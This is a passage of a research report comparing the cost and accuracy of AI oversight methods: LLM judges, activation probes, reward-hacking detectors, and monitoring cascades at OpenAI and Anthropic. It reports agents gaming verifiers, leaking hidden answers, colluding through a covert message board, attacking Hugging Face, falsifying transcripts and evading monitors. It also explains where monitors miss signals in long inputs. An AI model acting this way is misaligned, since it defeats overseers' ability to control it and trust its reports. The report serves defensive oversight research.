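| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 82.0 | 61.9 | 94.1 | $249.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 74.8 | 67.5 | 83.8 | $188.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning | 80.9 | 62.0 | 93.9 | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 75.7 | 58.9 | 91.2 | $15.45 |
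| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 71.0 | 58.9 | 84.3 | $9.53 |

The best judge cost 82 cents per task and came close to people at recognising which subgoals the agent had completed. Most of that cost came from reading the agent's record. Maximum reasoning added only 32% to Sol's cost and raised its step score by seven points, so a developer gains little by limiting reasoning on records of this length. Luna, the smallest model, cost a sixteenth as much as Sol and scored three points lower on completed subgoals. It was much worse at recognising progress (52.8 against 74.7), so whether it can replace Sol depends on which of these labels the developer needs.

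Extra judges of this kind would probably not fix the weakest result, feasibility, on which all 18 combinations scored between 54.0 and 67.5. People marked 15.3% of the labels as not feasible, while Sol did so for 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, so its errors lean towards "feasible". Wang and colleagues suggest that these labels are partly subjective, since a menu option can seem missing until someone finds it. But two people working independently agreed on them far more often than the judges agreed with people.

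A panel of models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but the researchers couldn't run one with this design. A request could contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 megabytes. Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or context length. A developer who wants several model families to judge long visual trajectories may have to give some of them only a sample of the screenshots.

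### Judges that search the record

A judge that can choose what to read may need only a small part of a long record. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built such a judge, a detection agent for training logs that contain the prompts, outputs and scores from every step. They trained models against an LLM judge with planted biases, such as a bonus for self-praise. The agent then had to find the step at which a model began to exploit the bias, without being given a description of the bias.

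The agent first compares early outputs with late ones and forms a hypothesis about what changed. It then measures how common the suspected shortcut is at points in between to narrow down where it began. If it halves the interval each time, it can find one step among 500 with nine measurements, and doubling the length of the log adds only one more.

Across six training runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference starting points by a total of 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. General coding agents given the same logs missed by 198 to 420 steps in total. Two simpler monitors, which assessed the steps one at a time, did not detect the problem in three of the six runs. A single output containing self-praise can look harmless, and a judge can see the shift only by comparing outputs from different stages.

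Halving works because a model that has learned a shortcut keeps using it. If an agent sends one private file to a stranger at step 87 and then carries on as normal, comparing early and late steps doesn't help locate that step. Halving could still work for actions with lasting effects. With snapshots of the environment, a judge could find the step at which an agent altered a test file, the way programmers search for the change that introduced a bug.

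Published comparisons don't yet show that agentic judges are generally better. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. These benchmarks mostly test which answer people prefer, so an agentic judge may have little missing evidence to find. You et al. call for tests designed for judges that gather evidence.

### When the evidence is outside the transcript

Reading more of the transcript can't help answer some questions. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking in benchmarks where agents work in a computer environment and a verifier scores the result. It describes two runs that both earned full marks.

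In the first case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which software checks each proof. It added a setting to its source file that turned off the central check, then submitted a false proof. The verifier correctly rebuilt the project from scratch, but the setting disabled the check there too. In the second case, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the public repository that contained the task, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Because its output was correct, inspecting the final state could not have revealed how the agent got it.

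The transcript shows more than the final state, but it can also mislead. During the Lean run, the agent also tried to tamper with stored build files but gave up. A judge reading the transcript sees two attempts to cheat, and needs the record of what entered the final submission to learn that one of them had no effect on the score. Transcripts also omit which folders the environment made available to the agent, which files the verifier read, and where the reward came from.

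BenchShield collects these facts from the system that runs the benchmark. Before any agent starts, it analyses the task for ways an agent could influence its own score. This analysis takes the same amount of work however many agents attempt the task. During a run, BenchShield records events such as the transfer of a file from the agent to the verifier. If the meaning of an event is unclear, it sends only the relevant evidence to an LLM auditor, so the auditor doesn't have to read the whole run.

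The researchers tested BenchShield on human-labelled trajectories from a set of 456, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs. It was 96% accurate at distinguishing runs that used an exploit from runs that merely had the opportunity, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcript. The gap depends partly on the task. The small encoder and LLM judges described earlier recognised hacked runs well from transcripts that included the agent's reasoning, but they didn't have to trace how an action reached the score. Facts missing from the transcript matter most for that tracing.

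The method works only if the developer controls the environment and can trust its logs. Developers still need LLM judges. In the telecom run, every file came through the permitted route, so only judging what the agent had downloaded could reveal the cheating.

### The investigation of 1,300 transcripts

The largest judging task with a published price followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through a specified weakness. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into this way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

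The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a system for distributing software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the scorer. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. They used an estimated $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all of them once would take 6.5 billion tokens and cost $26,000 at $4 per million, the price implied by the OSWorld-Pro bills for GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation cost about 15 times as much, which suggests that most of the money went on repeated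 searches, follow-up questions and written analysis.

Processing speed was also limited. OpenAI first allowed the team 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. At $4 per million input tokens, the whole budget would have bought 100 billion, which would have taken 42 hours to process at the first limit and about four at the last. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 160 working years to read the 6.5 billion tokens once.

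OpenAI's first filter took very little compute. The investigators searched the agents' transcripts for the name of the message board and found 1,196 that contained it. To see what the search had missed, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The filter worked because the board had a distinctive name that was already known. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the same search would not find those exchanges.

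Reading each transcript separately would have missed much of what happened, because one agent's odd request made sense only alongside another agent's reply. Comparing every transcript with every other would have meant checking about 840,000 pairs. METR avoided this by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, raised the same difficulty for routine monitoring. If agents coordinate, each transcript may look harmless on its own, and a monitor that summarises runs one by one can lose the pattern before a person sees it.

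The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, often with one agent directing many others. These analyst agents wrote more than a thousand pages. They overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and the team noticed some of their errors only much later. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second, asked to review the first's account, suggested that it might have been too harsh.

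About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no case of an analyst lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. Commenters on LessWrong asked whether the team could have used models from other companies, which is unclear from the report. By the estimate above, having three different models read every transcript once would have cost about $78,000 at Sol's prices, a fifth of what the investigation used. The team could then have followed up where the models disagreed, although models from different companies also share many errors.

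The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts, they made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the substitutions that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but several judges reading the same false record would have no reason to disagree about it. Logs from the surrounding system, like those BenchShield uses, would help only while the agents couldn't reach them. OpenAI says that by July 19, the day before it copied the message board for the investigators, agents had administrator rights on a cluster that ran the package system.

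METR has since called for broader investigations of such incidents, which it estimates could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The investigations would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Testing that directly would require running the agents again, which METR could not do for about 95% of those in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind them.

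## Whether cheap checks stay accurate on longer outputs and under training

An investigation like METR's costs about $300 per transcript, so few developers will do one for ordinary agent runs. Most runs will get a probe or a small judge, if they are checked at all. The accuracy figures for such checks come mostly from short outputs by models that weren't trained against the check. The check may miss a brief signal in a longer output, and a model trained against it may learn to produce outputs that it misses.

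### Probes trained on short prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind encountered the length problem with probes trained on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to a short request.

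| Check | How it combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | Peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | Highest token for each head | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
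| Rolling probe | Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | Learned weighted average | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Reads the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | Reads the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Each of the eight checks missed 9 to 14% of the short attacks, but on the long attacks, the share missed ranged from none of them to nearly all. A developer who tested only on short prompts would have had no reason to prefer the rolling probe to the attention probe.

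Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Learned weights can reduce this dilution, but it still grows with prompt length. If an attention probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens get 67% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but causes more false alarms as the text gets longer, and each extra head adds another maximum. The default MultiMax probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 82.1% for the 20-head version.

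The rolling probe combines the two rules. It gives each token j a score vⱼ and a weight αⱼ, averages them over every window of ten tokens, and takes the highest result:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

The average of ten independent scores varies about a third as much as a single score, so it is much less likely to be high by chance. A harmful passage of at least ten tokens keeps its full score regardless of the prompt's length.

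Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory and the software had to keep swapping them in and out. That may be acceptable for a probe that a developer trains once. But Kramár's group trained each design with 100 random seeds and searched through about 2,500 designs automatically, which would have multiplied the extra cost.

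Pairing a probe with a prompted model gave the best results. The probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap at most settings. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The attention probe therefore had an error of only 3.5%, slightly lower than Flash Lite's, despite missing 88% of long attacks. A developer concerned about long inputs should examine those misses separately.

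Google has since put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini. The study covers only what users send, not what the model writes. The rolling probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded to disguise them, and Flash missed 21%.

### Longer texts and agent sessions

Flash Lite's result suggests that dilution also affects models that read the text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers on harmful passages surrounded by neutral Wikipedia text. The share the classifiers caught fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same length instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution rather than length.

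One remedy is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flag the whole text if the classifier flags any piece. Without cutting, the average F1 score of six classifiers, which combines misses and false alarms, dropped from 83 on the shortest texts to 40 on the longest. With cutting, it dropped only from 85 to 79. The classifier reads the whole text first and then, if it finds nothing, reads the pieces, so it processes most harmless texts twice. Reading the pieces separately also can't reveal harm that depends on two distant steps of an agent's run.

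Some LLM monitors handle long sessions much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven on agent trajectories of 2 to 64 turns, giving them enough information to detect the violation. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict this drop.

A probe can also learn from long sessions directly. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe is a recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It updates a fixed-size memory at every token, so its computation per token doesn't grow with the session. It was trained on over a million labelled passages from agent sessions with a median length of 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. Because the labels were for individual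 passages instead of whole sessions, the probe learned which parts of a session were harmful.

With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large language model that read each passage with its context, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on labels from the same process that produced the correct answers. On isolated requests, the LLM classifiers did better than probes at low false-positive rates. Both probes and LLM classifiers also became worse at detecting harm later in long sessions, though only 29 test sessions had passages with more than 128,000 tokens before them.

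The probe slowed serving slightly, but by more than would be expected from the number of operations. With 64 users on four GPUs, running the probe on one of those GPUs cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss in output to 0.6% but required 25% more GPUs.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam, and the share that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.3% to 0.6%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, whereas a model trained against a check gets such feedback at every step.

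### How training changes the test

An ordinary accuracy test uses a fixed set of outputs. In training, the model keeps producing new outputs and gets more reward for cheats that the check misses. If a check catches 95% of existing cheats, training can make the other 5% more common until they make up nearly all the remaining cheats. The results for Goodfire's probes and the small encoder described earlier come from detection tests, so they don't show how accurate either would stay as a training signal.

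Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a loophole in the tests. Code that ran earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned 3 more, and a flag from the monitor cost 3. If the monitor catches a share p of cheats, the expected reward for cheating is

3.5 − 3p

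The model solved about 35% of problems honestly when cheating began to spread. With a 10% false-positive rate, an honest attempt was worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating is worth only 0.8 points. The two are equal when it catches 75%. Cheating therefore earns more if the model finds even one kind of cheat that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, even if the monitor's average catch rate is much higher.

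With real probes and LLM judges as monitors, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The researchers also simulated monitors by flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels at random. These simulated monitors matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher measured accuracy, because random errors give the model no pattern to learn. Training can also cause the length problem by itself. Probes that averaged over the response, or used only its last token, failed as the model's responses grew longer.

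Developers can discard flagged outputs instead of penalising them, so that the model gets less information about the monitor. For probes, this prevented the model's internal representations from shifting to lower the probe's score, though in some runs the model still learned to cheat. For LLM judges, it did not help.

### A penalty for shortcuts in code

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had more success using a probe as a penalty. They released 173,561 labelled trajectories in which Qwen3-8B wrote code, ran tests and revised its work. The prompts permitted shortcuts such as altering a test or hard-coding the expected output. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of trajectories contained a shortcut.

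The labels mark attempts to fool the grader, including those that failed. On tasks where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits recognised attempts with an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65. The same designs reached 0.96 or more when trained with labels for attempts.

The main version of the probe scores each token from the activations of two layers and averages the eight highest scores. It has an AUC of 0.987 and adds 3.2 milliseconds, compared with 25.5 milliseconds to generate a single token. Adding other readings of the activations and simple features of the finished files raises the AUC to 0.997 and the added time to 8.4 milliseconds. These results are for turns of at most 600 tokens. Among 200,000 tokens, the eight highest scores could easily all be high by chance, as with the MultiMax probes on long prompts.

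For reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues used the reward R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows results on new problems for an earlier version of the probe, which takes a learned weighted average over the tokens. In these runs, the model could pass some training problems only by cheating.

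| Penalty weight λ | Reward for a cheat that passes with ψ = 1 | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, a successful cheat gets a higher reward than an honest failure even when the probe detects it with full confidence, so perfect detection would not have been enough. In longer runs at λ = 1, cheating eventually fell to zero. At λ = 10, the version that averages the eight highest scores cut the share of cheats to 1.4%. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it cut the share from 95.9% to 4.0%.

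A detector based on word frequencies failed under the same pressure. Within 240 steps, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, which is far worse than guessing, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. The activation probe, which was not used in that run's training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. A developer could therefore keep one check out of training and use it as an audit.

Jiang's probe was trained on the same kind of task and cheat that it later penalised, while the standard probe in Wong's experiments was trained on other data, which probably explains much of the difference between them. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheats from their own environment, it suppressed cheating too. Jiang's probe transferred unevenly to another coding benchmark, where the version with learned weights had an AUC of 0.917 and the version that averages the eight highest scores had an AUC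 of 0.634. The good result therefore depends partly on knowing in advance what the cheating will look like.

### Video rewards that rise while quality falls

A monitor's score can be used in training as a penalty on the reward, which gives one number per output, or put directly into the loss, where the gradient indicates how to change each activation to lower the score. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared the two on a 20-billion-parameter model. Using their monitor's score in the reward kept cheating near zero in three runs. By step 720 of training with the score in the loss, none of the monitors they tried still flagged ready-made examples of cheating at the original thresholds. They suggest recalibrating or retraining monitors periodically, but did not test this.

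Latent reward models for video pass such gradients directly to the generator. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 against a frozen latent reward model. Without further safeguards, the videos began to blur after 15 updates and collapsed within 100, while the reward stayed near its maximum. The first three rows of the table come from a run that also included ordinary training on real videos. The last row shows results with the researchers' remedy. All columns except the reward are VBench scores out of 100.

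| Training | Reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Frozen reward model, step 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| Frozen reward model, step 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |
| Updated reward model, step 600 | – | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 |

Subject consistency rose with the frozen reward model because a subject that barely moves looks the same in every frame. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.75 and real ones at 0.55. The generator had moved to a region of the feature space where the reward model had no training data and gave uniformly high scores.

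Su and colleagues therefore update the reward model along with the generator. For each prompt they take a good real video v⁺, a poor real video v⁻ and a newly generated video g, and minimise

−log σ(r(v⁺) − r(g)) − 0.5 · log σ(r(v⁺) − r(v⁻))

The first part teaches the reward model to rank the good real video above the generator's current output. That alone could teach the model to recognise real footage instead of quality, so the second part also trains it to rank real videos against each other. The generator gets no extra reward once its video scores as high as the matching real one, and other terms keep its output close to real videos. Without these safeguards, updating the reward model only delayed the collapse, and the motion score rose to between 84 and 90 before falling below 20.

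The remedy needs no new human labels, but it does need more samples. The reward model's head takes ten steps, each on a fresh sample, for every step of the generator, so one generator update requires eleven samples instead of one. The run still took only about two hours on four GPUs. For a larger generator or a longer clip, generating the extra samples would take most of the compute. The remedy improved motion, but imaging quality ended about as low as in the run with the frozen model.

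### Whether ensembles hold up better for the same compute

There is some evidence that full ensembles resist this pressure. Coste and colleagues found that cautious five-member ensembles needed a much weaker restraint on the language model than a single reward model did, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining the members separately helped further. But five equal-sized members need five times the scoring compute of one, and a developer could use that compute to run a single better evaluator instead.

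Two recent results favour using a more capable evaluator. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles with single larger models that have the same total parameters or training compute, and most of the ensembles have higher loss. This evidence is indirect because it concerns text prediction, not reward models under optimization. Wong's group found that more capable judges lost less accuracy when used in training, although all had scored about the same beforehand. The model solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% with the weaker Qwen3 235B.

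Simulated monitors with random errors worked well, which supports using independent evaluators, because a cheat that fools one would seldom fool the others. Real judges were less independent. Training a model against Qwen3 235B lowered that judge's accuracy by 43 points, and three judges from other companies that were not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same outputs. Adding those three to a panel would have recovered only a little of the loss. The panel might have done better if the model had trained against all the judges from the start, but the researchers did not try that.

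None of these studies compares a full ensemble, several heads on one backbone and a probe by training the same model against each with equal compute. For short outputs, compute is hardly a reason to avoid the ensemble. In Jiang's training runs, a step took about 107 seconds. The probe added 0.1 seconds, and a monitor that needed another pass through the model added 0.7. Five such passes would add about 3% to the step time. The compute saved by a probe matters more when each evaluator has to read a long trajectory, but the code in these training experiments was short and the videos lasted a few seconds.

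If evaluators need regular updates, an ensemble also takes more compute to maintain. Five heads on one backbone could all learn from the eleven samples that Su's method already generates, with little extra compute, but they would share the features that the generator learned to exploit. Five separate reward models might not share those features, though each would need its own full training pass over every new batch.

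## What developers do when oversight competes for the budget

A company that trains and serves large models has to decide how many chips to set aside for monitoring without waiting for an equal-compute comparison of probes, panels and cascades. Those chips could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published overhead figures for some of their checks, and both have mostly chosen cascades whose first check uses very little compute.

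### OpenAI's layered monitoring

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI used a large model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor its internal coding agents. The model reviewed the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people.

By August the company had added a first check that used much less compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token a model generates and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators that use progressively more compute. The investigators search tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's October account of its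 internal monitoring numbers the stages, with activation probes as layer 0, a model-based reviewer as layer 1, an investigative agent as layer 2 and an automated investigation as layer 3. People respond to the final results.

OpenAI estimated in August that the overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Its post doesn't report what share of cases reaches each stage or how the 20% is divided among the stages. But probes use a negligible amount of compute, so nearly all of the 20% must go to the later stages. If the probes escalate 5% of trajectories, the later stages can use four times as much compute on each one as the agent used to produce it, or 20 times as much if the probes escalate 1%. If a reviewer the same size as the agent read every trajectory once, it would add about 100% in operations, though less in chip time.

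The system in the August post is a cascade, and the post doesn't describe several reviewers judging the same case side by side. Doubling the reviewers at every stage would bring the overhead to nearly 40%, while adding a few more probes would hardly change it. Misses also add up across the stages. If each of the four automated layers independently passes on 95% of the real problems it sees, 81% of all real problems reach a person.

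More compute for the later layers of oversight may not help if the record they read becomes less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded the internal monitors.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging something. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent can therefore keep working for up to an hour after the first flag. At one step every ten seconds, it could take 360 steps in that time, which is enough to delete a great deal, though perhaps not to complete a complicated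 attack.

For models at least as capable as Sol, the August rules require this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, they also cover all other inference with tools. In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. The system card describes the added compute as "significant" but gives no figure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this overhead.

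### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic's figures are for a narrower task, stopping people from getting Claude's help with things like biological or chemical weapons. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples that a model generates from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. One classifier screens the user's input and another screens Claude's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the method, says a prototype had high compute overhead and refused too many harmless requests.

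An updated version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed for inference and raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how AI companies screen their traffic, reports that the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The overhead figure is an estimate for chat. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the accompanying paper, explains that the researchers averaged the input and output lengths of 1,000 random Claude.ai exchanges and calculated how many tokens each classifier would process. For prompted classifiers that reason step by step, they also counted the reasoning tokens. Anthropic's trained output classifier produces no reasoning tokens because it returns a score from a head, like an ordinary reward model.

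The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), began with a classifier that uses more compute. This "exchange classifier" evaluates each response together with the conversation that led to it, because some harmful outputs look innocent on their own. The researchers then put lightweight classifiers in front of the exchange classifier to screen all traffic and added linear probes. According to the paper's abstract, the resulting system uses 40 times less compute than the baseline exchange classifier.

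*Exstill* reports that Anthropic estimates the new overhead at roughly 1% of compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. If that is a fortieth of the baseline, running the exchange classifier on everything would have added about 40%, well above the 23.7% that Anthropic had already said made its models more expensive to use. The new system also made fewer errors. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 per million, while the older one caused about 3,800 additional refusals per million.

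In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers got a modest improvement from combining an extra-small classifier with a small one. Combining the small classifier with a probe helped considerably more, although both had learned from the same kind of data. The probe's rankings were also less correlated with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings were with each other. The probe reads Claude's activations and the classifiers read text, so the probe added a more independent evaluation, based on different evidence, with almost no extra compute. When the probe decided which exchanges the small classifier would see, the pair was more robust than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute.

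The table collects the published overheads. "Harmless cases affected" means refusals for Anthropic's systems.

| System | What it covers | Added compute | Harmless cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Inputs and outputs of Claude | 23.7% | 0.38 points more than before |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Whole exchanges with Claude | About 1% | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, August 2026 | Training and evaluations with tools, and all use of Astra with tools | About 20% of the inference monitored | No figure |
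| OpenAI's monitoring of customers, September 2026 | All use of Astra with tools | "Significant" | No figure |

The OpenAI and Anthropic percentages aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI spends 20 times as much on safety. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for a few kinds of dangerous content, while OpenAI's monitors check long runs for many kinds of misbehavior, and decisive evidence may be spread over hundreds of steps. The percentages also have different bases. A reinforcement learning run uses compute to update the model as well as to generate outputs, so if generation takes 60% of the run's compute, a 20% overhead on inference adds 12% to the run.

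### The missing figure for reward models

These overheads are for monitoring. OpenAI's August post lists better reward models as a separate safeguard, under alignment, and gives no compute figure for them. The available training figures come from research groups and vary widely. The large judge in the *DecomposeRL* experiments used half the hardware, while Jiang's probe added about 0.1% to each training step.

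With a range this wide, a company could save a lot on reward models without anyone outside noticing. If it replaced five reward models with one, customers would see no difference, at least until the trained model learned to exploit the single reward model.

### Four kinds of cut

Developers who cut oversight to fit a budget can use fewer evaluators, use smaller ones, check only a share of the outputs, or allow less time. These cuts save different things and weaken oversight in different ways. The table applies the first three to the earlier example, in which three judges check every step of a 200-step trajectory at Opus 5.5 prices with caching. In the table, smaller judges cost a sixteenth as much, which was the price gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on OSWorld-Pro.

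| Oversight | Average price per trajectory | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges on every trajectory | $14.94 | – |
| One judge instead of three | $4.98 | Any warning from disagreement |
| Three smaller judges | $0.93 | Accuracy on harder questions |
| Three judges on a random tenth of trajectories | $1.49 | Nine out of ten isolated incidents |

Cutting the number of judges saves the least here, and it may also lose the least when the judges are strongly correlated. Recent evidence mostly suggests that developers are increasing the number instead. In November 2026, OpenAI started a pilot, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring in training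 and deployment, and adversarial audits. However, these are additional organizations and methods, and they don't show whether more than one reward model scores each output in training.

The use of smaller evaluators is much better documented. OpenAI moved from a large model that read finished sessions to a design in which probes run first. *Exstill* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks a policy. Smaller, faster classifiers select what it assesses, and it sometimes runs asynchronously so that responses need not wait for its verdict. *Exstill* concludes that nearly every design choice in such systems is made to stay within the budget for delay and compute, and that each saving brings a loss elsewhere.

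Whether a small first check reduces oversight depends on what it misses. Anthropic's new system made fewer unnecessary refusals and was more robust than the old one, so it's hard to call it a reduction in oversight. The August post includes no miss rate for OpenAI's probes.

### Partial coverage and the Hugging Face incident

Random sampling, as in the cascade audits described earlier, finds common bad behaviors but misses most rare ones. OpenAI instead chose which workloads to monitor by risk. Before August, it concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which the company considered the most dangerous because they combined advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. Its monitoring did not cover all other training runs and inference with tools.

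The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why that gap matters. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On that timetable, even an hour's delay would have left people plenty of time to intervene.

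The incident is strong evidence that incomplete monitoring can be harmful, but it doesn't show why the coverage was incomplete. OpenAI doesn't say, either in the passage Henry quotes or in the August post, that it was saving on monitoring. The company may have misjudged which workloads were dangerous, or it may not have finished building the system. OpenAI also made its estimate of a day's warning after it knew what the agents had done.

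Outsiders can't easily check how complete monitoring is. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is reassuring only if employees notice more than the obvious cases. A company could provide much of the missing information by publishing the share of outputs it monitors in each kind of deployment and the share of planted attacks that reach human review.

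### Less time for testing

The clearest reports of reduced oversight concern the time allowed for safety testing. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, when they previously had several months. People familiar with the process attributed this to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

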